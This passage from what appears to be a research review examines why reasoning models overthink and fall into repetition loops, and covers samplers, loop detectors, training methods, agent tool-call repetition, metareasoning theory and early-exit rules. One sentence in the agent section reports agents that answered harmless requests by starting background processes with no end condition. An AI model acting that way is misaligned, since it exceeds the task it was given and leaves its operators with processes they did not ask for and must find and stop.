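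The sampler can then make the loop permanent. Many open-weight models use top-p sampling by default, which keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold such as 0.9 and discards the rest. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, point out that once the next token of a loop has a probability of at least 0.9, top-p with that threshold discards every other token. Suppose a model is repeating a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 0.95. Without top-p, it completes another copy with probability 0.95²⁰, or 0.36, so the loop soon ends. With a threshold of 0.9, the model has no other token to choose at any step, so it repeats the sentence indefinitely.

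Chen and Wang measured this in eleven open-weight models by feeding them up to 200 copies of each text. With a top-p threshold of 0.9, escape was impossible throughout the last ten repetitions for 71% to 100% of the texts, depending on the model. Without top-p, escape was always possible but could still take a very long time.

### Temperature and other sampling remedies

The proof example shows why a higher temperature helps. The restatement has a probability of 0.30 and each of the five possible next steps has 0.14, so the model always restates under greedy decoding. It restates 90% of the time at a temperature of 0.2, 48% at 0.5, and 30% at 1. A few attempts are then enough to get past the restatement.

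But the model still can't tell which of the five steps is correct. At a temperature of 1, it takes the correct one with probability 0.14, compared with 0.70 for the teacher, so it takes many wrong steps first. Pipis and colleagues measured the extra steps in a variant of the puzzle whose training walks sometimes try a wrong spoke and come back. At a temperature of 1, the trained model averaged 67.4 steps per walk, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and reached the goal in 72% of the puzzles, while the perfect learner almost always reached it. When the only problem was a small persistent bias, the same temperature raised accuracy to about 99%, and the walks were as short as the teacher's.

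Raising the temperature has a similar limit in real models. It mostly stopped the OpenThinker3 students from looping, but their responses were still much longer than their teacher's. Duan and colleagues found that numerical loops persisted even at a temperature of 1.

Raising the temperature may also fail once a loop is under way. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, applies top-p before temperature by default. If top-p leaves only one token, no temperature can bring the others back. Removing top-p alone isn't enough. Chen and Wang asked Qwen3-4B for 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, and 59 of them looped until the 3,000-token limit under the default settings. The number fell to 53 with top-p off and the temperature still at 0.6, and to 24 at a temperature of 1.

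Another approach is to penalize repetition. DRY, a widely used sampler, lowers the probability of a token more sharply the longer the repeated string it would extend. To protect formatting, it restarts its count at line breaks, colons and quotation marks, so loops made of short lines can survive. In 1,800 structured outputs from five models, DRY reduced the number of loops that reached the limit from 319 to 150. It also lowered accuracy on two mathematics benchmarks by 2.5 to 14.2 points, because derivations must constantly repeat expressions. Chen and Wang replaced this penalty with one that grows with the number of times the same continuation has already occurred. Only one loop then reached the limit, and accuracy in mathematics returned to normal. Such a penalty gets the model out of the loop without teaching it the step it was missing.

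### Detecting a loop early

A program can easily recognise a loop once the text repeats. Duan and colleagues tried to predict statement loops beforehand, using the change in activations that precedes them. A probe gives each sentence *i* a score *x*ᵢ for how much the model's activations resemble those in a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *x*ᵢ − *r*)

Here *r* is the average score in normal traces, so the total stays near zero during ordinary reasoning and grows only when high scores persist. If *r* is 0.2 and four sentences score 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 1.0, the totals are 0, 0.7, 1.3 and 2.1. The detector raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for a set number of sentences. If the threshold is 1 and the total must stay above it for two sentences, the alarm comes at the fourth sentence.

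Across eight models, the detector caught 64% to 76% of loops before the text began to repeat, on average 37 to 51 sentences ahead. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal traces. Duan and colleagues consider this rate low, but their test sets contained about as many looping traces as normal ones, and loops are much rarer in ordinary use. If 60 of 1,000 traces loop, a detector that catches 76% of loops and falsely flags 28% of normal traces will flag about 46 traces correctly and 263 wrongly. An alarm is therefore too weak as evidence to justify ending a trace, though it could trigger something milder, such as a temporary change in sampling.

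### Training against repetition

If loops come from learning errors, better training should reduce them. In the puzzle with five equally likely spokes, Pipis and colleagues changed the training walks so that each spoke became slightly less likely after a visit. The model trained on these walks never revisited a spoke under greedy decoding and solved every puzzle. For language models, they similarly suggest choosing traces in which the teacher tries something new when it returns to an earlier decision point, and adding short hints at steps the student model finds hard. They have not yet tested either idea on a real reasoning model.

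*Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) changes how reinforcement learning assigns credit. Its method, DASH, splits the trace at each point where the model states an answer and assigns credit to each segment separately. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and a trace states 12, confirms it, and then changes it to 15. The standard method treats every token in an attempt alike, so it penalizes the whole trace. DASH gives a little credit to the reasoning that led to the first 12, gives credit for the confirmation, and penalizes the stretch that led to 15. The penalty per token grows over that stretch to three times its initial size. Further confirmations of the same answer would earn less and less credit.

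On four sets of competition and university-level problems, DASH raised a 4B model's average accuracy from 57.0% to 57.5% with the standard training method and from 58.1% to 59.5% with an improved version of that method. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 4.1 points. With the improved version, the 4B model wrote 41% less often that it was abandoning an approach, but its responses were no shorter on average, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points.

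DASH is better suited to a model that reaches a right answer and then abandons it than to a model that gets stuck before reaching one. If a trace never states the right answer, DASH neither rewards nor penalizes the reasoning before the first stated answer. It would therefore not penalize a loop like the one about letter pairs.

### Agents that repeat tool calls

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Its loops are easier for outsiders to study because the tool calls are visible even when the reasoning is not. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents repeated a tool call with identical arguments. They compared agents that choose one call at a time with agents that write a complete plan and revise it only when a call fails. The table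 shows the results on questions that require several Wikipedia searches.

| Model | Repeats a call, one step at a time | Repeats a call, full plan |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-235B (without reasoning) | 0.4% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.5% | 5.9% |

The two reasoning models repeated themselves far more than the other two, and reasoning models also produce most of the statement loops in text. When Otani and colleagues made the search tool less reliable, Gemini 3 Flash repeated a call on 67% of the questions. In one case, it searched for the occupations of the film director John Schlesinger, got an error, and sent the same search again. A single repeated call may be harmless, but on two other sets of questions where the model often repeated itself, working one step at a time also lowered its accuracy by 15 and 17 points. Otani and colleagues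 suspect that writing out the whole remaining plan makes the model reconsider its strategy, whereas an agent that chooses only the next call faces almost the same decision after every failure.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) uses a stricter definition, the same call at least three times in a row, and reports it in 12.4% of one unnamed model's runs. Another model in that evaluation got stuck while trying to quit, and repeatedly announced that it was giving up because the system did not respond. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents with access to email and chat got into long conversational loops and responded to harmless requests by starting background processes with no condition for ending them.

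Randomness seems to help agents too. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that a model trying to open a mechanical puzzle box repeated fewer sequences of actions and succeeded more often when its observations contained moderate errors. A more direct remedy is to tell the agent that it is repeating itself. The software in *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026) does this after two identical actions in a row and suggests a different strategy when it detects a longer repeating pattern.

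Some agent loops are caused by the code around the model rather than the model itself. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) searched the code of real agent projects for loops that could run forever. In 69% of its findings, the programmers had set no limit on retries, tool calls or conversations between agents. For example, one program keeps asking the model for a plan until it gets one it can read. A better model would make such a loop less likely to start, but only a limit in the code guarantees that it ends.

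## Does metareasoning theory explain overthinking and loops?

*MetaCtrl* (2026) treats overthinking as "a failure of resource-rational metareasoning", in which a model keeps reasoning when the expected benefit no longer justifies the computation. That description could be right without explaining why the model keeps going.

Suppose a model answers 2 + 3 within ten tokens and then reasons for another 890. By the standard of metareasoning theory, it should have stopped at ten, because the extra tokens had almost no chance of changing the answer. Comparing the model with that standard shows where it went wrong and how many tokens it wasted. It doesn't identify the cause, which is whatever one would have to change to get a different result, such as the training reward, the training algorithm or the sampler.

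Metareasoning theory works well as a standard for when a model should stop thinking and as a way to diagnose overthinking. By measuring the value of continuing, Zhou and colleagues found that their small models mostly wasted tokens and only occasionally lost right answers. It is much less clear that the theory identifies what causes overthinking and loops.

### Free tokens

The best candidate for a cause that comes from the theory itself is how little training penalizes extra tokens. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu et al., 2025) uses the usual reward, which depends only on the final answer, so length isn't penalized unless the response hits the token limit.

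Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, the model's answer has a 98% chance of being right, and a check of 1,000 tokens would raise that to 98.1%. If the training reward has no penalty for tokens, the check adds 0.001 points on average, so the model should do it. If the user would deduct 0.00001 points per token, the check uses up 0.01 points and lowers the overall score by 0.009. A model that runs the check is therefore overthinking by the user's standard, even though it is metareasoning well under the reward it was trained on.

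If models overthink because training doesn't penalize them for using tokens, adding a penalty should reduce overthinking. De Sabbata and colleagues added one, and their models wrote shorter traces than models trained with STaR, which ignores length, with no clear loss of accuracy. The penalty therefore matters, but it could shorten traces even if its absence didn't cause overthinking. Even without a penalty, the STaR models wrote traces about 15% shorter than the same models did when imitating worked examples. These were not reasoning models, and STaR learns only from successful attempts, so reinforcement learning on a reasoning model may well behave differently.

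The formula supports the same conclusion. Once an answer is settled, stopping now and finishing the trace are equally accurate, so continuing has exactly zero value if the reward doesn't penalize extra tokens. Since both choices earn the same reward, the missing penalty explains why training doesn't correct a model that rambles, but something else must cause the rambling.

*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) tracks problems that a model already solved in every attempt when reinforcement learning began. The training algorithm, GRPO, scores each attempt against the average for the same question, so a question has no direct effect on training when every attempt is right. Traces on these problems still grew longer. The paper's explanation is that hard problems teach the model to write words that open a new stretch of reasoning, and the same network then writes them on easy problems too. A penalty on each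 token would counteract this, because the shorter of two right answers would score higher and training on easy problems would then favour shorter traces.

Some of this behavior appears before reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had not yet undergone that training, already wrote "Aha" and "wait" while solving math problems.

### Length bias in the training algorithm

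Liu and colleagues proposed a competing cause, unrelated to the reward's value. GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then divides the attempt's effect on training by its length in tokens.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question, two right and two wrong. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the right attempts have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1.

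| Attempt | Length in tokens | Advantage | Push on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 200 | +1 | +0.005 |
| Right | 2,000 | +1 | +0.0005 |
| Wrong | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
| Wrong | 2,000 | −1 | −0.0005 |

A positive push makes a token more probable, and a negative push makes it less probable. Each token in the long wrong attempt gets only a tenth of the negative push that each token in the short one gets. The model therefore learns to give shorter right answers and longer wrong ones, although the reward does not depend on length.

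Liu and colleagues removed both divisions and compared the corrected algorithm with ordinary GRPO on a 1.5B model learning competition mathematics. Responses got longer as the reward rose with both algorithms, so the bias can't explain all of the growth. With ordinary GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had started to level off. The corrected algorithm prevented most of this later growth, and the model trained with it gave substantially shorter wrong answers on test problems. Liu and colleagues also examined five open-source versions of PPO, an older algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them.

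Later work makes the effect look smaller and less uniform. *R²PO* (2026) compares an early and a later stage of GRPO training on 100 grade-school problems. The average wrong answer grew from 281 to 295 tokens, while the average right answer stayed at 212. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong responses from a 1.7B model tended to be longer than right ones under GRPO, but harder problems would produce that pattern even without any bias. Whether responses grow or shrink also depends on the mix of right and wrong attempts. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) notes that GRPO favours shorter responses when it trains only on right attempts and longer ones when it trains only on wrong attempts. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), these effects roughly balance in GRPO, but in GSPO, a related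 algorithm, the effect of right attempts dominates and responses shrink.

Length bias is a real cause, but it is a poor explanation for the 890 tokens wasted on 2 + 3, because it favours shorter responses when the answer is right. It explains long wrong answers much better. Metareasoning theory would not have led anyone to this bias, because it comes from the arithmetic of the training update and finding it required reading the code.

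### Changing the price in the prompt

If a model had learned to weigh the benefits of more thinking against its drawbacks, it should think differently when those drawbacks change. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this by giving seven models, including two versions of DeepSeek-V4, exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions. Each exam showed the points for every question and set one token budget for the whole exam, so using more tokens on one question left fewer for the others.

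The table shows how the tokens spent on a question correlated with its place in the exam, its difficulty and its points. A correlation of zero means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Questions in exam | Place in exam | Difficulty | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | +0.33 | 0.00 |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.26 | +0.04 |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | +0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order until the tokens ran out. In one set of ten-question exams, 32% of the reasoning went to questions that the same model had failed even with up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. When the hardest questions came first and carried the fewest points, the DeepSeek-V4 models scored 16 to 19 points lower than when the easy, valuable ones came first.

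Telling the models to plan made them spread their effort but not aim it. On 20-question exams, the five smaller models made a real attempt at 54% of the questions instead of 40%, yet the correlation with points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. Simply giving every question an equal share of tokens in a separate prompt beat the models' own allocation by 5 points on the longest exams. (Separate prompts also stop the questions from interfering with one another, so not all of that is due to allocation.)

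Penalizing length during training shortens reasoning traces, but stating a penalty in the prompt hardly changes how models distribute their reasoning across questions. The simplest reading is that models learn roughly how long to reason about each kind of question and don't recalculate when the stakes change. Developers could presumably train them to respond to point values in the prompt, as they already train them to respond to effort settings.

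### Does anything in the model choose?

One could object that this was predictable, because nothing in a language model chooses computations. No part of the model lists the possible next steps, estimates what each is worth and compares the best with stopping. On this view, a model can't misjudge the value of thinking, because it never estimates that value.

The reply is that the theory can evaluate a policy, meaning any rule that maps situations to actions, even if nothing inside the system makes a choice. Hansen and Zilberstein's planner only looked up its stopping decisions in a table, and Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality depends on how well a program performs, not on what it represents. Researchers can likewise pause a reasoning trace, compare the model's accuracy if it answers there with its accuracy if it continues, and find that it ran past the best stopping point.

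I think the reply succeeds for the standard and the diagnosis but not for the cause. 

To show that a model kept thinking because it overestimated how much the next step would help, researchers would need to find something inside the model that tracks this expected gain, then show that changing it changes when the model stops. They have used probes to find information about correctness in activations, but have not shown that models use this information to decide whether to stop.

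### Loops as misjudged value

In metareasoning theory, exact repetition has almost no value. If a model can already predict its next sentence word for word, writing it uses tokens without changing the model's beliefs. Looping can lower the expected score even when token use isn't penalized. A model with a 25% chance of guessing the answer loses an expected 0.25 points if it loops to the token limit and never answers.

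But a standard that rules out loops doesn't predict when they will occur. Nothing in the value of computation implies that small models should loop more than large ones, or that output format should matter. Chen and Wang found that, under default settings, Qwen3-4B looped on none of their prose prompts and on 21% of those asking for structured output. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 7% and 16%.

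The theory's best defence is that a looping model has learned a poor estimate of the value of its next step. Suppose solving a problem earns 1 point and each attempt deducts 0.02 points. When the model is stuck, a fresh attempt succeeds 20% of the time, but once that attempt has failed, repeating it in the same way might succeed only 1% of the time. A model that still acts as if the chance were 20% values every retry at +0.18 points instead of the true −0.01, so it never stops retrying.

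Some traces look like this. Duan and colleagues describe models at the start of a loop as "unable to derive a solution yet unwilling to terminate", and loops often follow a remark that the model can't solve the problem but might try something else. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) separates tight loops, which repeat a short string of tokens, from "doom looping", in which a model spends thousands of tokens rephrasing the same uncertain fact without settling it. Misjudging the value of further thinking is a much more natural explanation for doom looping than for tight loops.

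Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, found related evidence in visual puzzles. On the same puzzle, people's successful attempts typically lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, whereas models' failed traces were about 26% longer than successful ones. Wang suggests that people sometimes give up when progress looks unlikely, while models keep treating another step as promising. Wang also allows that training may have made length itself rewarding, and GRPO's length bias would produce long failures too. Each model tried each puzzle only once, so the same-puzzle comparison is between different models, and the wordier ones may simply have been weaker.

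Pipis and colleagues offer a rival account, that loops come from errors in learning. Their strongest evidence here is that small networks looped after training only to imitate walks through a graph. That training had no reward and no penalty for using tokens, so the networks had no value of thinking to learn wrongly. Duan and colleagues' results for base models, which have not been trained with rewards to reason, also fit this account. Qwen3-8B fell into numerical loops on 21% of Duan and colleagues' problems as a base model and 19% as a reasoning model.

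Duan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the model's activations that distinguished looping from normal reasoning with over 99% accuracy. The activations therefore contained information that something had gone wrong while the loop continued. Anyone who attributes loops to misjudged value has to explain why this information did not lower the model's estimate of the value of further thinking.

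### Observations that would tell them apart

The two accounts make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter intervenes.

| Change | If the model misjudges value | If it has learned a step badly |
|---|---|---|
| Make tokens more expensive in the prompt | It gives up sooner | Little changes |
| Raise the temperature | It keeps reconsidering, in new words | Exact repetition ends, but progress stays slow |
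| Use harder problems | It loops wherever success still seems possible | It loops at the steps it learned badly, even if another model finds them easy |
| Tell it that it is repeating itself | It stops or changes its approach | It leaves the loop but soon gets stuck again |

The exam results on price are evidence against misjudged value, although Fan and colleagues measured overall effort rather than loops. The temperature results support learning errors as the explanation for exact repetition, since most exact loops disappeared at higher temperatures in Pipis and colleagues' tests, while the student models' traces stayed longer than their teacher's. The extra length is ambiguous, because doom looping would also produce it.

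Both accounts predict more loops on hard problems, so difficulty alone can't show which is right. However, student models looped far more than their teacher on the same problems, which suggests that the cause lies in what the students learned. Misjudged value also doesn't easily explain the Phi-4 models that got stuck after finding the answer, because they had no solution left to search for.

The most informative test would be to tell the model that it is repeating itself and compare the effect with that of an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The comparison is needed because any new sentence interrupts the repeated text that the model is copying, so a warning might work for reasons unrelated to its meaning. If only the warning helps, and the model then tries something new, that would support the explanation that loops come from misjudged value.

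For now, learning errors are the better explanation of exact repetition. Doom looping is still open.

### An agent that reasons about its own computation

*Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) shows what metareasoning can add. It describes an agent built at Meta in which an explicit controller decides what to compute and workers do it. Each worker is either a single call to a model or a coding agent with tools.

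Each cycle of the controller has four stages. If the agent has a proof with one doubtful lemma, the Assess stage records that the lemma is unverified. Propose lists possible next steps, such as checking the lemma or starting a new proof. It isn't given the remaining budget, so that it also lists steps that would use much of it. Evaluate weighs the options against the budget and picks one, using a judgement in words rather than a calculation of the value of computation. Dispatch either writes the worker's instructions and selects which earlier results the worker will see, or ends the run by submitting a stored answer.

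Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a "direct control" agent that used the same models and workers but chose each action in a single call, given the whole history. Each agent could make up to 100 model calls per problem, including the controller's own, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the task is to rebuild a program from its documentation and behaviour. Each cell gives the score under direct control, then with metareasoning.

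| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini (long reasoning) | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

Metareasoning did better in all twelve comparisons, but some gains were tiny, and the proof benchmark has only 30 problems. On a small budget, the overhead could outweigh the benefit. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6% with metareasoning and 62.7% without.

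If anything, these results suggest that direct control stopped too soon, not that ordinary models overthink. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control used about 18% of its 1,200 calls, while the metareasoning agent used nearly all of its allowance. The controller's instructions for Assess are to continue by default, which may explain part of the difference. Running longer didn't help much by itself, though. As the budget grew, direct control with Opus 4.8 went from 376 calls to 768 but gained less than three points.

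Better judgement of finished work probably helped. On the proofs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's workers scored 0.55 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, where chance is 0.5, while the controller's verdicts scored 0.88. But the agent also differed from direct control in its memory and in the short summary it carried between cycles. Dahal and colleagues didn't test these parts separately, so it is unknown how much the stopping decisions contributed.

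The metareasoning agent did worse than direct control on chess problems. A preliminary look at the runs suggested that extra checking had unsettled answers that were already correct, so an explicit metareasoning step can itself cause overthinking.

By the test that follows from bounded optimality, the agent shows that direct control was not the best available program for these tasks at the larger budgets, at least if we count resources in model calls. This finding is about how to organise a run of many calls, and it does not establish whether the models end each trace at a sensible point.

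## What happens to the answer when thinking is cut off from outside?

A model that would normally reason for 8,000 tokens but has to stop at 2,000 may give the same answer, a worse one or none, depending largely on how it is stopped. The crudest method is to halt all output at a limit. Other methods include making the model answer at that point, stopping it once its answer appears to have settled, or asking it in advance to reason less.

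### Budget forcing

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) introduced budget forcing, which inserts or suppresses the marker that ends a model's thinking. They fine-tuned an ordinary 32B model on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace written by a Gemini model. The software can end the thinking of the resulting model, s1-32B, by inserting the end marker, optionally followed by "Final Answer:", or prolong it by replacing the marker with "Wait". In one example, the model counts the r's in "raspberry", gets two and tries to stop. After the software inserts "Wait", the model rereads the question, counts again and gets three.

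Extending the thinking in this way raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, a gain of two problems on a 30-problem exam. There is even less evidence that the choice of word matters. When the software blocked the marker twice, the model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm" and did no better on two other benchmarks. The gains levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into a loop.

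Later work mostly casts doubt on forced extension. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" can raise accuracy, lower it or leave it unchanged. Most answers barely change, and on some problems the model alternates between answers. The paper attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer thinking under budget forcing to short limits, which lower accuracy by forcing premature answers. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) finds that accuracy rises at first and then falls as the forced extensions continue.

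Extra thinking helps only if it corrects more answers than it spoils. Suppose a model gets 60% of problems right, and adding "Wait" to prolong its thinking corrects 6% of its wrong answers and spoils 4% of its right ones. Both changes amount to 2.4 points, so its accuracy stays the same. A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to correct, so at the same rates it would lose accuracy.

Forcing an answer at a limit is much more useful. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) limited Qwen3.5-4B to about 4,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond's graduate-level science questions. About 96% of its responses hit the limit. Closing the thinking block and allowing a short answer raised accuracy by 56.2 points, far more than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The gain was 14.5 points on programming problems and 8.9 on AIME. They also tried "Wait" on a version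 of the model trained under a 4,000-token cap. It wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per response, and its accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA and 5.0 on programming but did not improve on AIME.

In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) measured how much accuracy depends on where the reasoning is cut off. They gave Qwen3-14B 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, with up to ten options per question. When the model finished reasoning before the cut, they kept its answer.

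| Thinking tokens before the cut | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50.4% |
| 512 | 60.0% |
| 2,048 | 70.8% |
| 8,192 | 76.6% |
| No cut | 76.8% |

A model forced to answer early uses its unfinished reasoning. When Carlon and colleagues replaced a partial trace with an equally long one from another question, the model's accuracy fell by 17.8 points.

### One limit for thinking and answer

If a single token limit covers both the thinking and the answer, and nothing forces an answer, the thinking can use up the tokens the answer needs. *The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the damage on the 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems of GSM8K, using Qwen3-8B, which can answer with or without thinking.

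With a limit of 512 tokens, 37.4% of the traces finished, and 99.0% of those gave the right answer. The limit cut off the other 62.6%, of which 31.8% counted as correct. Overall accuracy is the average of the two, weighted by how many traces fall into each group:

accuracy = 0.374 × 0.990 + 0.626 × 0.318 = 0.569

Without thinking, the same model scored 93.1% under the same limit and used 152 tokens on average instead of 460. With a limit of 256 tokens, only 1.4% of the traces finished, and accuracy was 18.0% with thinking and 87.5% without.

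By the same formula, if the accuracies of finished and cut traces stayed the same, thinking would match the 93.1% accuracy reached without it once (0.931 − 0.318)/(0.990 − 0.318), or 91%, of the traces finished. This is a rough estimate because traces that finish early tend to be on easy problems. As a longer limit lets harder ones finish, accuracy on finished traces will probably fall below 99.0%. In practice, thinking caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens.

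The 31.8% is generous, because when the scoring software found no stated answer in a cut trace, it used the last number as the answer. Nie and colleagues report that overall accuracy drops below 6% without this fallback. Truncation alone can't explain that drop, since the correct answers in finished traces are enough for 37% overall accuracy. The stricter scoring must also have rejected many finished answers because of their format.

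Larger models can lose more accuracy under the same token limit because they write longer traces. At 512 tokens, a 27B model finished only 0.7% of its traces and scored 18.4%, compared with 95.5% without thinking. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the 8B model scored 54.8% with thinking and 68.4% without it at 2,048 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, it scored 71.0% with thinking and 68.6% without it.

The remedy is to reserve tokens for the answer. In Nie and colleagues' method, the model first tries to answer without thinking. If it runs out of tokens, it starts again with thinking on. If that trace is cut off too, the model reads what it has written and answers with thinking off, using a separate token allowance. On the 106 MATH-500 problems that reached this last step, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 35.8%. With a thinking limit of 2,048 tokens, the method scored 67.2% on the whole benchmark, 12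 points more than the same procedure without the separate allowance. But answering directly was still better at that limit, scoring 68.4% with little more than a third of the tokens.

### Rules that stop when the answer looks settled

A fixed limit stops a model at the same point whether it has just found the right method or finished its work long ago. An early-exit rule is meant to distinguish these cases while the model is still thinking.

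The most direct approach is to check whether the answer has stopped changing. Every few hundred tokens, software forces an answer from a copy of the trace. If two or more answers in a row agree, the software stops the original trace and returns that answer. On the divisor problem from the introduction, the forced answers might be 147, 21 and 21, and the rule would correctly stop at the third. But if the software forces two answers before the model has done the second division, both may be 147, and the software would return the wrong answer.

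ThinkBrake, the rule that Song and colleagues developed, needs no forced answers. At the end of each sentence, it compares the probability of the end marker with that of the most probable other token. It ends the thinking when

log( *p*(best other token) / *p*(end marker) ) ≤ τ

For the Qwen3 models, τ is 0.1, so thinking ends only if the end marker is at least 90% as probable as the most probable other token. If "Wait" has probability 0.60 and the end marker 0.40, the logarithm of their ratio is 0.41 and the model continues thinking. If the probabilities are 0.42 and 0.40, the logarithm is 0.05 and thinking ends, although greedy decoding would have written "Wait".

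Under greedy decoding, this has the same effect as adding a fixed bonus to the end marker's score after every sentence. ThinkBrake makes the model more likely to stop but doesn't check whether its answer is right. The ratio matters because two small probabilities differ by little even when one is many times the other. If the other token has a probability of 0.06 and the end marker 0.001, the difference is only 0.059, but the other token is 60 times as probable. A version of the rule based on the difference lowered one model's accuracy on GPQA from 64.1% to 47.0%.

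A third approach uses a probe on the model's activations. After each paragraph, the probe estimates the probability that the current answer is correct, and the software ends the thinking once the estimate passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9 and successive estimates of 0.35, 0.60 and 0.93, the model would stop after the third paragraph. The probe takes little computation, but it needs training on traces with known answers, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests such probes transferred poorly to unfamiliar kinds of question.

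Song and colleagues tested ThinkBrake on six benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table gives averages.

| Model | Accuracy, full thinking | Accuracy, ThinkBrake | Thinking tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% | 79.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% | 77.4% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% | 82.0% | 15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% | 82.6% | 8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.9% | 63.2% | 30.0% |
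| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.8% | 72.7% | 13.5% |

For four of the six models, the savings had almost no effect on average accuracy, but the averages obscure large losses on hard problems. Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025, and to 53.3% under a rule based on answer agreement. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the same model scored 94.2% with no thinking and 94.3% with full thinking, so almost any stopping rule would look good there.

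The right threshold also depends on the model. Phi-4-reasoning needed a τ of 2.5, which ends the thinking even when another token is 12 times as probable as the end marker.

### How the rules compare

Guan, Li and colleagues compared three kinds of rule, assuming each made the best choices possible in hindsight. Routing decides before the model starts whether it should think fully or not at all. A fixed budget gives each question its own limit, and early exit chooses a stopping point in each trace. To match the accuracy of full thinking, routing would need 71.4% of the usual thinking tokens, about twice as many as fixed budgets and five times as many as early exit.

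This ranking follows from the definitions, because perfect early exit can stop anywhere that perfect routing or a perfect budget can, so it isn't evidence that real early-exit rules beat simple budgets. When Guan, Li and colleagues tested one public method of each kind, with ThinkBrake representing early exit, all three fell short of what was possible with hindsight. Some shortfall was inevitable because the hindsight results include lucky answers. But the token counts leave out the computation needed for each rule's signal, which makes the real methods look more efficient than they are.

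Zhou and colleagues did count some of that work. They replayed stopping rules on finished traces, gave each rule only the information available at that point, and counted each forced answer as 48 tokens. Their own rule, the drift alarm, stops the thinking when a trained predictor estimates that the current answer has been getting worse.

| Rule | Accuracy, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Accuracy, 7B | Tokens, 7B |
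|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full thinking | 77.3% | 2,808 | 77.5% | 3,015 |
| Drift alarm | 74.5% | 2,624 | 73.8% | 2,767 |
| Vote among forced answers | 71.8% | 3,087 | 65.0% | 3,315 |
| Answer agreement | 65.5% | 1,625 | 61.3% | 1,535 |

Voting used more tokens than full thinking because of all the forced answers. Answer agreement saved over 40% of the tokens but lowered accuracy by 12 to 16 points, presumably because a model that hasn't solved a problem yet can repeat the same wrong guess.

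None of the 44 usable configurations for the 1.5B model, and none of the 21 for the 7B model, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even an oracle corrected only two traces for each model, so there was almost no accuracy to gain. At 1.5B, the rules that saved tokens lowered accuracy by between 0.9 points (one trace out of 110) and 45.5 points. ThinkBrake also lost accuracy on the 7B DeepSeek model, which both groups tested. It saved 23% of the thinking tokens on MATH-500, but accuracy fell from 93.8% to 92.0%.

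Dong and colleagues let the operator decide in advance how much loss to accept. The operator sets a limit on the share of all questions that full thinking answers correctly but shortened thinking doesn't. With a limit of 5%, at most 50 questions in 1,000 may go from right to wrong. The procedure uses sample questions from the operator's own workload to find stopping rules that pass a statistical test for this limit, then picks the one that uses the least computation.

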